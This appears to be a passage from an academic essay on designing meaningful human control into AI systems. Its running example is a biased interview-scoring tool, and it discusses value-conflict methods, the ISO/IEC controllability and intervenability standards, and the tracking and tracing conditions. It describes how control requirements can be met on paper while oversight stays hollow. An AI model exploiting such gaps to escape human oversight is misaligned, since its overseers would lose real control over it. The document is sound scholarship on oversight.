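|---|---|---|
| A recruiter spends at least five minutes on a case before confirming a rejection | Check the time logs | Makes understanding possible |
| A recruiter can reverse any proposed rejection alone, before the applicant hears of it | Reverse some test cases and see whether the invitations go out | Is a means to the norm |
| Recruiters catch at least nine in ten planted errors | Count the errors they catch | Is a goal that contributes to the norm |
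| Recruiters earn no bonus for speed | Read their contracts and targets | Removes an obstacle |

If the employer plants only ten errors, a recruiter who catches 70% of errors on average still has about a 15% chance of catching nine or more and passing the test. With fifty planted errors and a pass mark of forty-five, that chance drops below 1%. But reviewing fifty cases at five minutes each takes more than four hours, so the employer would have to spread them over several weeks.

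Suppose the software proposes 600 rejections a day and the company has two recruiters, each with six hours a day to review them. That gives them 72 seconds per case, hardly enough to watch an applicant answer one question. If they spend the required five minutes on each case, they review 144 a day and leave 456 rejections unreviewed.

The specification therefore shows that control conflicts with speed and cost before anybody has written any code. Van de Poel describes four ways of handling a conflict between values, which lead to very different recommendations for the company.

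#### Optimising

A company that optimises scores its options on a common scale and picks the highest. Suppose that 30 of 600 proposed rejections are wrong, that the company wants to catch as many of these errors as possible, and that a recruiter catches 20% of errors with 72 seconds per case and 70% with five minutes. If the recruiters look briefly at all 600 cases, they catch six errors. In the same time, they could study 144 cases chosen at random and let the other rejections stand, but those cases would contain about seven errors, of which they would catch five. The company therefore chooses the brief review, although it gives up the understanding that the norm requires.

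The result also depends heavily on estimates. If the hurried glance catches fewer than about 17% of errors, careful study wins.

The problem gets harder when the company wants to assess control, speed and cost together. In 2005 the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting also applies to engineering design. Suppose a company can only rank its options on each value. With three or more options, no general rule can combine those rankings into an overall ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem hard to give up. For example, no single value may determine the result, and adding a third option may not change the order of the other two. The company can avoid this problem by measuring everything in a common unit, such as euros, but it must then decide how many euros a recruiter's understanding is worth.

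Some researchers still want to optimise oversight. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for scoring options on several measures, to find where human intervention does the most good. The work is in progress, and nobody has yet evaluated the proposed methods in the field.

#### Satisficing

Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. No design qualifies if the company insists on five minutes for each case, 600 decisions a day and two recruiters. Reviewing every case properly would take 50 hours a day, which requires nine recruiters. If the company keeps two, it can either reject at most 144 people a day and send the rest to the next round, or do without the software.

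This is unwelcome to the company but useful, because a minimum stops it from sacrificing human control for speed. But a five-minute minimum also rejects a design that takes four minutes and fifty seconds, even if recruiters who use it catch more errors. A limit based on a duty to the applicant deserves more respect than one chosen because five is a round number.

#### Respecifying

A team can also go back up the hierarchy and look for another specification that still respects the value. Refrigerator makers did this in the 1990s, when they had to replace coolants that damaged the ozone layer. They had specified that a safe refrigerator needed a coolant that does not burn, which ruled out some of the coolants best for the environment. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant, and a German testing institute approved the refrigerator as safe. Safety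 came to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which manufacturers could achieve with coolants such as propane.

The employer might respecify its norm so that no rejection is final until the applicant has had the chance to ask for a recruiter's review. Two recruiters can then handle the reviews as long as no more than 24% of the rejected applicants ask. But applicants who never learn why they were rejected have little reason to ask, so the company could meet its new norm by withholding its reasons, which would weaken the value behind the norm. The refrigerator makers preserved the value of safety when they respecified their norm, because people who want a safe refrigerator want one that doesn't explode.

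#### Innovating

The last approach is to look for a design that avoids the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west. Environmentalists and fishermen objected that a dam would ruin the estuary. The country eventually built a barrier that normally lets the tide through and closes when a flood threatens, an idea a group of students had worked out in 1972.

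The employer could replace the videos with two written answers of a hundred words each, which a recruiter can read in less than a minute. The software would only sort the applications, and a recruiter would read every one. The five-minute minimum would then no longer be needed, because it was meant to ensure understanding. The planted errors would show whether a minute is now enough.

Van den Hoven thinks that people in this position have a duty to innovate. If we cannot now meet two moral obligations together, and an innovation could let us meet both later, we ought to work on the innovation now. He admits that this duty is odd, because philosophers normally say that we can only be obliged to do what we can do, and an inventor may fail. The duty also does little for the people who apply while the company is still inventing. It seems sensible to enforce the minimum in the meantime, look for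 a better design, and trade values off only among the options that meet the minimum.

Besides conflicts between values, there may be disagreements between the people involved. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise tends to suit whoever has most power, which in hiring is rarely the applicant. He is more hopeful about what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a conclusion for different reasons. For example, the company's lawyers and recruiters may both want the specification to require the five-minute review, the lawyers because they fear a lawsuit and the recruiters because they dislike signing things they have not read.

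### What the technical standards say

Designers can take some of their vocabulary for human control from existing standards. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) extends to AI the software quality standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It includes two qualities that concern control. User controllability is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in an AI system's functioning in good time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.

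The standard distinguishes user controllability from intervenability, although their definitions sound alike. It lists user controllability under usability, with other qualities that make a product good to use. It describes intervenability as more fundamental, requiring that the operator be able to see the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. In the hiring tool, a recruiter relies on user controllability to pull one application back from rejection, while an engineer who discovers the bias towards a regional accent relies on intervenability to suspend the scoring.

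Both definitions refer to a degree without giving a number, so the employer still has to decide whether "in good time" means an hour or a week. Neither definition requires the person who intervenes to understand the case. The standard treats transparency, or how well the system's makers inform the people concerned, as a separate quality. An employer that wants the norm in the constructed example would have to specify both control and transparency, and then add the time to use them.

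These definitions may change, because a second edition is in preparation. ISO's page for ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* lists it as a draft open to comment from national members. The software-quality site arc42 lists a final draft, and its table of qualities still includes intervenability, under security. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024) adopted the 2023 text unchanged, so the standards bodies of 34 countries must implement it. The European draft of the new edition is ISO/IEC (2026). ISO and IEC are also revising their companion document, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, which supplies measures for these qualities. A company that writes "intervenability" into a contract should therefore specify the edition.

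ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, goes further into how control works. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

Much of the document is about control transfer, in which one controller hands over a set of switches or functions to another. A handover takes time and other resources, and either side may be uncertain during it. Suppose a recruiter suspends the interview software halfway through a batch. She needs to know which rejection letters have already gone out, because she cannot unsend them. The document warns designers about such irreversible side effects.

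ISO and IEC also want developers to test whether a system can be controlled. TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing and on validation after the fact. For the hiring tool, a functional test would check that the software stops scoring when the recruiter suspends it. A non-functional test could measure how long the handover takes and how many letters go out in the meantime. Supporters of designed control have asked for something similar.

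Controllability still falls short of human control, because a controller in TS 8200 may be "human or another external agent". A system that obeys only another program can therefore be fully controllable. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but a system can be controllable without human oversight.

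TS 8200 gives the example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted that the applicant will not repay. According to ISO/IEC, the system has failed to operate as specified but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. An unjust rejection by the interview software is very similar. If engineers intervene only in unsafe states, nothing will prompt them to act when the software turns away a good applicant. TS 8200 defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, so an employer could count wrongful rejections as unsafe, but would have to say so in the specification.

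IEEE 7000, the engineering standard that value-sensitive design led to, sets out a process instead of defining qualities. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler describe the method behind it, which grew partly out of a five-year standardisation project that began in 2016. The method specifies activities and roles for companies but no list of values, so each company has to discover for itself which values matter in its case.

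The process starts with a rough account of how the system will operate and where its boundaries lie. Spiekermann and Winkler tried it on a start-up that offered medical consultations by video. The start-up planned to use another firm's video service and to store health data with a cloud provider. If someone hacked the cloud provider, patients would blame the start-up, however secure its own software was. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend that a company test for controllability by checking whether it can access the parts of its partners' systems that it depends on. This was hard for the start-up because customers have little influence over a standard cloud service, so it needed to find an unusually open provider.

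The employer with the interview software is in much the same position. It can write any norm, but if the vendor will not show how the software produces its scores, the recruiters cannot understand the cases. The employer then has to make control a condition of the purchase. Spiekermann and Winkler tested the method in four case studies of their own, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standardisation project and the main author of its first drafts, so an outside evaluation would be welcome.

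### Can a requirement measure a value?

The employer could meet every requirement in the table and still lack human control. Peter Kroes and Van de Poel gave a reason for doubt in 2015. Engineers can measure temperature objectively because it belongs to a network of well-tested theories and procedures, which they can use to check whether a thermometer really measures temperature. Moral values have no such network, so a designer who chooses a measure for a value has to judge that it is a good measure, which Kroes and Van de Poel call a second-order value judgement. Verdiesen explains that these judgements undermine the validity of the measurement, meaning the claim that it measures the value at all.

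The hiring example involves many such judgements. A clock can measure five minutes objectively, but it cannot establish that five minutes is enough for understanding. To plant an error, somebody must first decide which applicants deserve to go through, which is the same question the software got wrong.

The employer may also meet the requirements without achieving the value they were meant to serve. A recruiter can open a case, leave it unread for five minutes and confirm the rejection. She may learn to recognise the planted errors because they all come from the same template. Worst of all, the employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Nobody there knew that the software favoured a regional accent, so nobody would have planted a case to test for it, and the recruiters could catch every planted error and still miss that injustice.

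According to Kroes and Van de Poel, technical codes and standards can help keep the measurement of values from being arbitrary, because they represent a reasonable agreement, reached by committees, on how to measure something. Verdiesen points out that standards can lag behind technical and social change, and that designers who apply them still have to use their own judgement. Kroes and Van de Poel advise designers to tie each measure to other considerations as well, such as definitions from moral philosophy or the law and experience with earlier designs. Verdiesen takes this advice so far that she uses her own hierarchy to orient and inspire her research, not to specify and test requirements.

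That may concede too much. The objection is strongest when an employer meets a requirement and claims on that basis that humans are in control. It is much weaker when the employer fails to meet the requirement. If recruiters have 72 seconds for each case, or cannot reverse a result, hardly anyone will insist that the recruiters are in control, whichever theory of control they prefer. Such requirements are therefore better for exposing false claims of human control than for certifying true ones. Exposing false claims is useful when companies can advertise "human oversight" without saying what the humans do.

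Certification is difficult because, as Van de Poel acknowledges, there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He suggests speaking of "design for privacy" instead of "privacy by design", since no design will settle every question about privacy. The same caution should apply to "human control by design".

Of the things Kroes and Van de Poel would tie a measure to, definitions from moral philosophy matter most here. The five-minute rule must rest on an account of how much a recruiter has to understand before it is fair to hold her responsible for a rejection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control offers such an account, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have derived from it four properties for designers to aim at.

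## Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013 a British minister assured parliament that people would always control the operation of weapon systems. A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. The ministry had written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. If both statements held, a weapon could be under human control even if nobody had looked at the target.

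Article 36 replied that someone always sets a few parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so setting parameters cannot be enough. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three elements:

- Information: the people who plan and launch an attack know about the target area, why an object came up as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
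- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The restriction to individual attacks mattered because a commander who releases a weapon that makes many attacks cannot consider each target in time. Others soon dropped the restriction. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that "meaningful human control" was coming to mean control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, depending on the speaker.

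Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016. They base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The second premise is why critics judged "a human in the loop" to be too weak a safeguard. Roff and Moyes admit that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a definition, and they expected politics to settle what counts as meaningful control.

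A person in the loop may also control the wrong part of the process, like the employer who can change the pass mark but not the weight the interview software gives to an accent.

Those who agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" still disagreed about when a human has to decide. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell wanted a person to decide shortly before each attack. Roorda thought that a commander could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand, even if nobody took part in the attack itself. Judging between these views is hard without a theory of what control is for. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the concept still has no universally accepted definition. The most developed proposal is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, which starts from the idea that control has to be good enough to make someone responsible.

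### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophical debate about whether and how people control their own actions. Libertarians about free will believe that humans are responsible because they have a special power to act outside the chain of causes. Machines lack this power, so a libertarian may conclude that responsibility disappears as soon as a person hands a decision to one. Free will sceptics think that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, provided that the causes are of the right kind. Only compatibilism leaves room to ask whether a particular machine preserves responsibility or destroys it.

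In an influential 1998 account, the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the mechanism that produces the action must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the person's own.

A mechanism is responsive to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and act on them. If someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees a person in the street needing help, he may know that he ought to go out and could do so safely, but his phobia keeps him indoors and would do so whatever reasons he had for leaving. He is therefore not responsible in the way that a lazy neighbour would be. The definition concerns how the mechanism is disposed to work, so it does not require anyone to be able to bring the other circumstances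 about.

The ownership condition excludes people whose decisions come from brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. To own a mechanism, a person must believe, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken ownership of the coin in this sense. They knew it was random when they chose it and cannot blame it afterwards.

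Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to include other people and machines, drawing on a school of philosophy that regards tools as parts of human thinking. On this view, the mechanism by which the employer rejects an applicant consists of the software, the pass mark, the old evaluations and the recruiters. One can then ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it.

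### Tracking

To make responsiveness precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, but this definition has counterexamples. Suppose you are watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you leave the room to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Later play resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and justified, but it was not knowledge, because you based it on last year's match.

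Nozick explained what is missing with four conditions for a person S to know a proposition P:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Your belief about Federer fails the third condition, because you would have believed the same thing if he had gone on to lose. The fourth condition covers other circumstances in which P is still true, so if he had won in a slightly different way, you should still have come to believe it. A belief that meets all four conditions "tracks" the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

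A machine can track a fact if its output depends on whether the fact is true. A weapon that tracks whether there are children at a target should report them if they are there and report none if they are not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must also track the moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Their first necessary condition of meaningful human control is that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many layers of software or equipment separate the people from the system's effects.

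One example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but it had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not.

| Picture | What a classifier that tracks the animal answers | What a classifier that tracks snow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
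| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

If the test pictures resemble the first two rows, both classifiers classify every picture correctly. Their results differ only on pictures like those in the last two rows, which a developer has to seek out.

The interview software has the same fault. It gives high scores to current employees with good evaluations, which looks like success, but it does so partly because of their accents. The employer could detect this by having an actor record the same answers in two accents. If the score changes, the software is tracking something other than the applicant's suitability. This test goes further than the planted errors in the specification above because it examines why the software gives a score. The employer can run it before any applicant is harmed, but only if somebody thinks to check accents.

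No system that learns from data will pass such tests every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that designers may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They would require greater reliability from a care robot that should notice a patient's distress than from a robot in a shop.

### Tracing

People are sometimes responsible for harm that they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to react, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive, so his responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

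When machines are involved, responsibility usually traces back through several people. Modern aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from one another, and pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency. They may override it in certain cases, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Van den Hoven argues that because a pilot in such an emergency has almost no time to think, he has a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, or to have someone check it for him. If he neglects this duty and later cannot avoid a collision, the responsibility traces back to the neglected check.

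But the pilot cannot inspect everything, so he has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed and the pilot did all he reasonably could, responsibility traces to whoever failed. Designers must not make the pilot's inquiry impossible or unduly difficult. A vendor that refuses to explain its interview software's scores fails in this duty, because it stops the employer from checking whether the software allows fair hiring.

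The second necessary condition is that one can trace whatever the system does to "a proper moral understanding" in one or more of the people involved. There must be at least one human, somewhere in the system's design or use, who meets two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately react to them morally, because of those effects and their own role.

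This partly answers the question of how much a recruiter must understand before it is fair to hold her responsible for a rejection. She needs to know what the software can and cannot judge, and that a rejected applicant may rightly hold the decision against her. She would need training beforehand, because five minutes with one recording teach her neither. The five minutes serve the tracking condition instead, since they let the whole arrangement respond to facts the software has missed.

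The words "in a position to understand" can help an applicant, because a recruiter remains responsible even if she refuses to read an explanation on her screen. But they can also hurt the applicant, because a system can count as under control even if the person who could understand it never tries to.

### Designing more than the machine

Both conditions apply to the whole socio-technical system, so designers can do more to satisfy them than improve the device, for instance by making a car better at recognising pedestrians. They can also change its surroundings, for instance by giving automated vehicles a separate lane with no pedestrians, and design institutions, such as training, licences and rules about who does what.

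Changing the surroundings is often the easiest option. Article 36 noticed a version of this in naval guns that shoot down missiles automatically. The argument for their legality was that the operators understood what would trigger the sensor and controlled where and for how long it was active. In the hiring case, replacing the interview videos with written answers would help because the software would have no accents to analyze.

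Institutions matter most for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander can control a weapon without being near it or acting just before it fires, but they disagree that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Ordering generals to assess all this does not make them able to do it, so designers also have to find out, with psychological research if necessary, whether the people in the system are able and motivated to do their part.

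### A gap between two people

A single person has to meet both requirements of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, which they regard as the commanders' job. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has bad intentions, and the two groups together meet both requirements, but no single person does, so there is a responsibility gap.

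The same thing could easily happen in hiring. A data scientist at the vendor knows the software confuses accent with conscientiousness but assumes recruiters will catch the mistakes. The head of recruitment knows she answers for rejections, but she believes the brochure's claim that the software is fairer than her staff.

In this gap, unlike the one Matthias described, somebody can predict what the learning machine will do, but the information has not reached the person who feels responsible. A good organisation could close such a gap, perhaps by making the data scientist brief the head of recruitment and sign the briefing. Design offers a more obvious remedy for this gap than for any other in the debate.

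### Near and distant reasons

The original theory left open how a designer should find the relevant reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) try to organise these reasons, using the example of cars that a person can either drive or switch to an automated mode. They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

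Mecacci and Santoni de Sio begin with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which distinguishes three levels of control in driving: strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). On this model, a passenger who names a destination has some control over a robot taxi. They think this standard is too undemanding. The model also covers only the individual driver and does not distinguish human controllers from artificial ones, although only humans can be responsible.

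They replace the three levels with a continuous scale of reasons, ordered by how closely each influences the system's behaviour. Reasons all along the scale can explain the same right turn. The driver's intention to turn is a proximal reason. Her plan to get home is more distal, because it is more complex and affects the car only through many smaller decisions. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distal still, and they belong to governments and communities as well as drivers.

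A fatal crash in 2016 shows why the scale is useful. A Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. The company pointed out that the driver had to stay alert and that the car had repeatedly warned him to take the wheel. If we consider only proximal reasons, the driver was in control, since the car would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that intention. It could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane once he had ignored its warnings.

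Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. This follows from the tracking condition, under which control depends on whether a system does what the relevant people have reason to want, not on how often they operate it directly.

As an example of a design policy, they suggest two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
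2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

Two invented drivers are used to test the rules. Lucy dislikes automation and drives herself home through thick fog. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car takes over and steers around it, because her intention to go straight ahead conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same spot and sees the wreck, but he is tired and tries to drive on. The car disables his pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on a safety vest and help, because his plan conflicts with the legal duty to assist accident victims.

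Lucy would probably be grateful for what her car did. John's case is more troubling, because the car counts as under meaningful human control just when the only human in it loses control. Control lies with the legislators who created the duty to help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this result, and they note that another policy could give drivers more freedom. People may reasonably disagree about which reasons a car should track.

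A more distal reason is also not always more important morally. In the hiring case, a recruiter's wish to finish by noon should give way to the law against discrimination, and the two rules give that result. But suppose the company has an old policy of preferring people from the region, which the law allows, and a recruiter wants to consider an outsider fairly. The policy is more distal, so the rules would give it priority. A designer can use the scale to list the relevant reasons but needs some other standard to rank them.

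### What kind of reason?

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose a sales director wants the software to favour applicants with a regional accent because he believes customers like it. That belief, together with his desire for sales, is his motivating reason. If customers do not care about accents, he has no normative reason of this kind. If they do care, he has one, but the injustice to applicants may outweigh it.

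Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of intentions and plans, which resemble motivating reasons because they are states of mind. A critic sympathetic to the theory has argued that this must be wrong, because the theory builds on Fischer and Ravizza's. An addict who takes a drug has a motivating reason, since he wants the effect and believes that the drug will produce it. But Fischer and Ravizza deny that he is in control, because he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. On this view, the theory should therefore require systems to track normative reasons.

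On the normative reading, engineers have to ask whether the sales director is right. If tracking concerned motives, they could satisfy him by copying his prejudice accurately.

The normative reading creates a problem for the scale, however. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hoped the scale would show who is in control by showing whose reasons the system follows. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a normative reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If an applicant's suffering counts against an unjust rejection, it counts equally for the vendor, the recruiter and the legislator, and software that responds to it is not responding to any one of them. One could reject those moral theories or return to motives, but the critic prefers a third solution, in which tracking tests how the system behaves and tracing alone identifies who is responsible. This seems sensible,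 and it gives designers two jobs that they can test separately.

### Four properties applied to the hiring tool

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the two conditions to give engineers something they could work with more directly. They consider each property necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short.

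#### An explicit moral domain

Makers of automated cars specify an "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the automation can work, such as motorways in daylight. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. Everyone knows that a hammer can injure a person but ought not to be used that way. With a complicated AI system, the difference between what it can do and what it ought to be used for is less obvious, so the designers have to write it down.

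For the interview software, a technical boundary might limit it to scoring clear recordings of answers to questions from its training data. A moral boundary might forbid it from rejecting anyone because of accent, disability or nervousness on camera. The technical boundary is easy to enforce because the program can refuse a bad recording, but the moral one is much harder because the software has no simple way to detect that it is relying on an accent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will stay blurred, and want people to decide when the system may cross them. Those people must also be free to decide that AI should not be used for a particular task.

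#### Compatible representations

People and software need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. For example, nobody steers a car if the driver believes that the car is steering while the car's program assigns the steering to the driver.

In hiring, people are likely to disagree about what words mean. An employer who asks for "creativity" may mean finding new solutions for customers, while an applicant may take it to mean artistic talent. In the software, the word stands for whatever pattern of faces, words and voices was associated with high marks in past evaluations. The employer could at least make such mismatches visible by defining each trait for the job, publishing the definitions to applicants and requiring explanations of the software's scores in those terms.

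#### Ability, authority and responsibility

The third property is the rule from human factors that the manager with the final say over hiring broke. One can write it as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. The manager breaks the rule at the first step, and a recruiter with 72 seconds per case has a milder form of the same problem. The employer can fix this by giving the recruiter more time and better explanations, which would raise her ability, or by moving some of her authority and responsibility to someone better placed. It must not leave the responsibility with her just because moving it would be inconvenient.

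However, the rule sets an upper limit on each person's responsibility but no lower limit, so an employer could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. The rule protects the recruiter from unfair blame but doesn't help the applicant. It therefore has to be combined with the tracing condition, which requires that someone be responsible.

#### Links between human decisions and machine actions

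The last property requires both forward and backward links. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should be aware of their responsibility when they make it, and an investigator should be able to readily trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which did not require explicit records.

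When the employer sets the pass mark, the screen could show how many applicants each setting would exclude and include a field for the name of the person choosing. If a rejected applicant complains, the record should identify that person and whoever chose the old evaluations as training data. A values hierarchy can be part of this record, since it links each requirement to the value behind it. In the original story, the managers who wrote the evaluations had no forward link, because they did not know that software would learn from them. The employer could not have repaired this afterwards. It would have had to tell the managers before they wrote the evaluations, or decide not to use them.

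All four properties come in degrees, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give no general answer to how much of each is enough.

### Attempts to measure control

Some engineers have tried to quantify the theory, mostly for automated driving. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method that he and his colleagues developed for the tracing condition. They divide the driving system into its components, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment. They then use a "cascade" model to score how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control.

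How such a score combines its parts matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor rates each of the two people in the hiring case from 0 to 1.

| Person | Understands the software | Accepts responsibility for its effects | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist at the vendor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head of recruitment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Under the tracing condition, a single person must meet both requirements. An assessor should therefore take the lower of each person's values in the two middle columns, and then the highest of those results, which is 0.2. An assessor who instead takes the best value in each column will report 0.9 for both and conclude that the system is under excellent control, even though no one scores well on both, which is the gap the theory was meant to reveal.

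Tracking is harder to score. Calvert writes that the reasons a system should follow need to be defined and validated for each system, but his framework does not cover the technical side of this. It maps everyone who can influence an autonomous technology, from its user to designers, regulators and society, and the routes by which each can improve it. He adds one principle to the original theory, redundancy, so that control is not lost when one person or component fails. Research on tracking continues at Delft, where Suryana (2026) wrote the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. Less work exists outside driving, and according to Calvert, nobody has yet developed a framework for explicitly applying the theory in healthcare.

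Mary Cummings has proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. She argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation and that machines already do some tasks better, so it would be wiser to certify machines for those tasks than to insist on human control. Calvert replies that certification fits within the theory of meaningful human control, because the certifier is one of the humans to whom the system's behaviour can be traced.

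This reply may make the tracing condition too easy to satisfy. A certifier who tested the interview software two years ago and has not seen it since could meet it on paper. If that is enough, the condition excludes very little. A better condition would require that the certifier can withdraw the certificate and must examine the system again when it changes.

### Testing the theory

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. They may come from users, designers, legislators or anyone else involved, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which ones are relevant is a moral judgement. This weakens the theory as a protection for the rejected applicant. An employer could argue that the relevant reasons are its own wishes to save time and to hire people like its current staff, and that the software tracks them well. Nothing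 in the definition refutes this. A separate argument is needed to show that the applicant's claim to fair treatment is relevant, and the stakeholder analysis of value-sensitive design would at least ensure that the claim is considered.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain a military advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, wicked as they are, and she understands what she is doing. This seems right, because the theory is meant to establish who is responsible, and she plainly is. An employer that deliberately screened out people from another region would also have such control, and the applicant would know that the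 employer was to blame.

However, the verdict fits badly with the normative reading of tracking. The commander has no good reason for her attack, so on that reading the weapon is not tracking any reason that it should. It would then fall outside meaningful human control, even though the commander is clearly to blame. The easiest solution is again to use tracing to determine who is responsible. A failure of tracking would then mean that the system behaves badly, but it would not excuse the person who made it do so.

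The requirement of at least one informed human is more problematic. Suppose one engineer at the vendor fully understands the software and accepts that people may blame her for what it does. She has asked her managers to remove accent from the scoring, and they have refused. She meets both parts of the tracing condition but controls nothing, and a company could employ someone like her just to have a person to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven surely did not intend this, since they write elsewhere that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. But their formal definition mentions only understanding. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility rules out this case, because the engineer has no authority over the scoring and therefore cannot bear responsibility for it.

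One such person may also be too few. Meeting the condition establishes that someone is responsible, but not that everyone who should answer does so. Even if the engineer did have authority, the managers who chose the training data and the employer who bought the product without asking questions would still have contributed, so a company's account would be incomplete if it named only the engineer.

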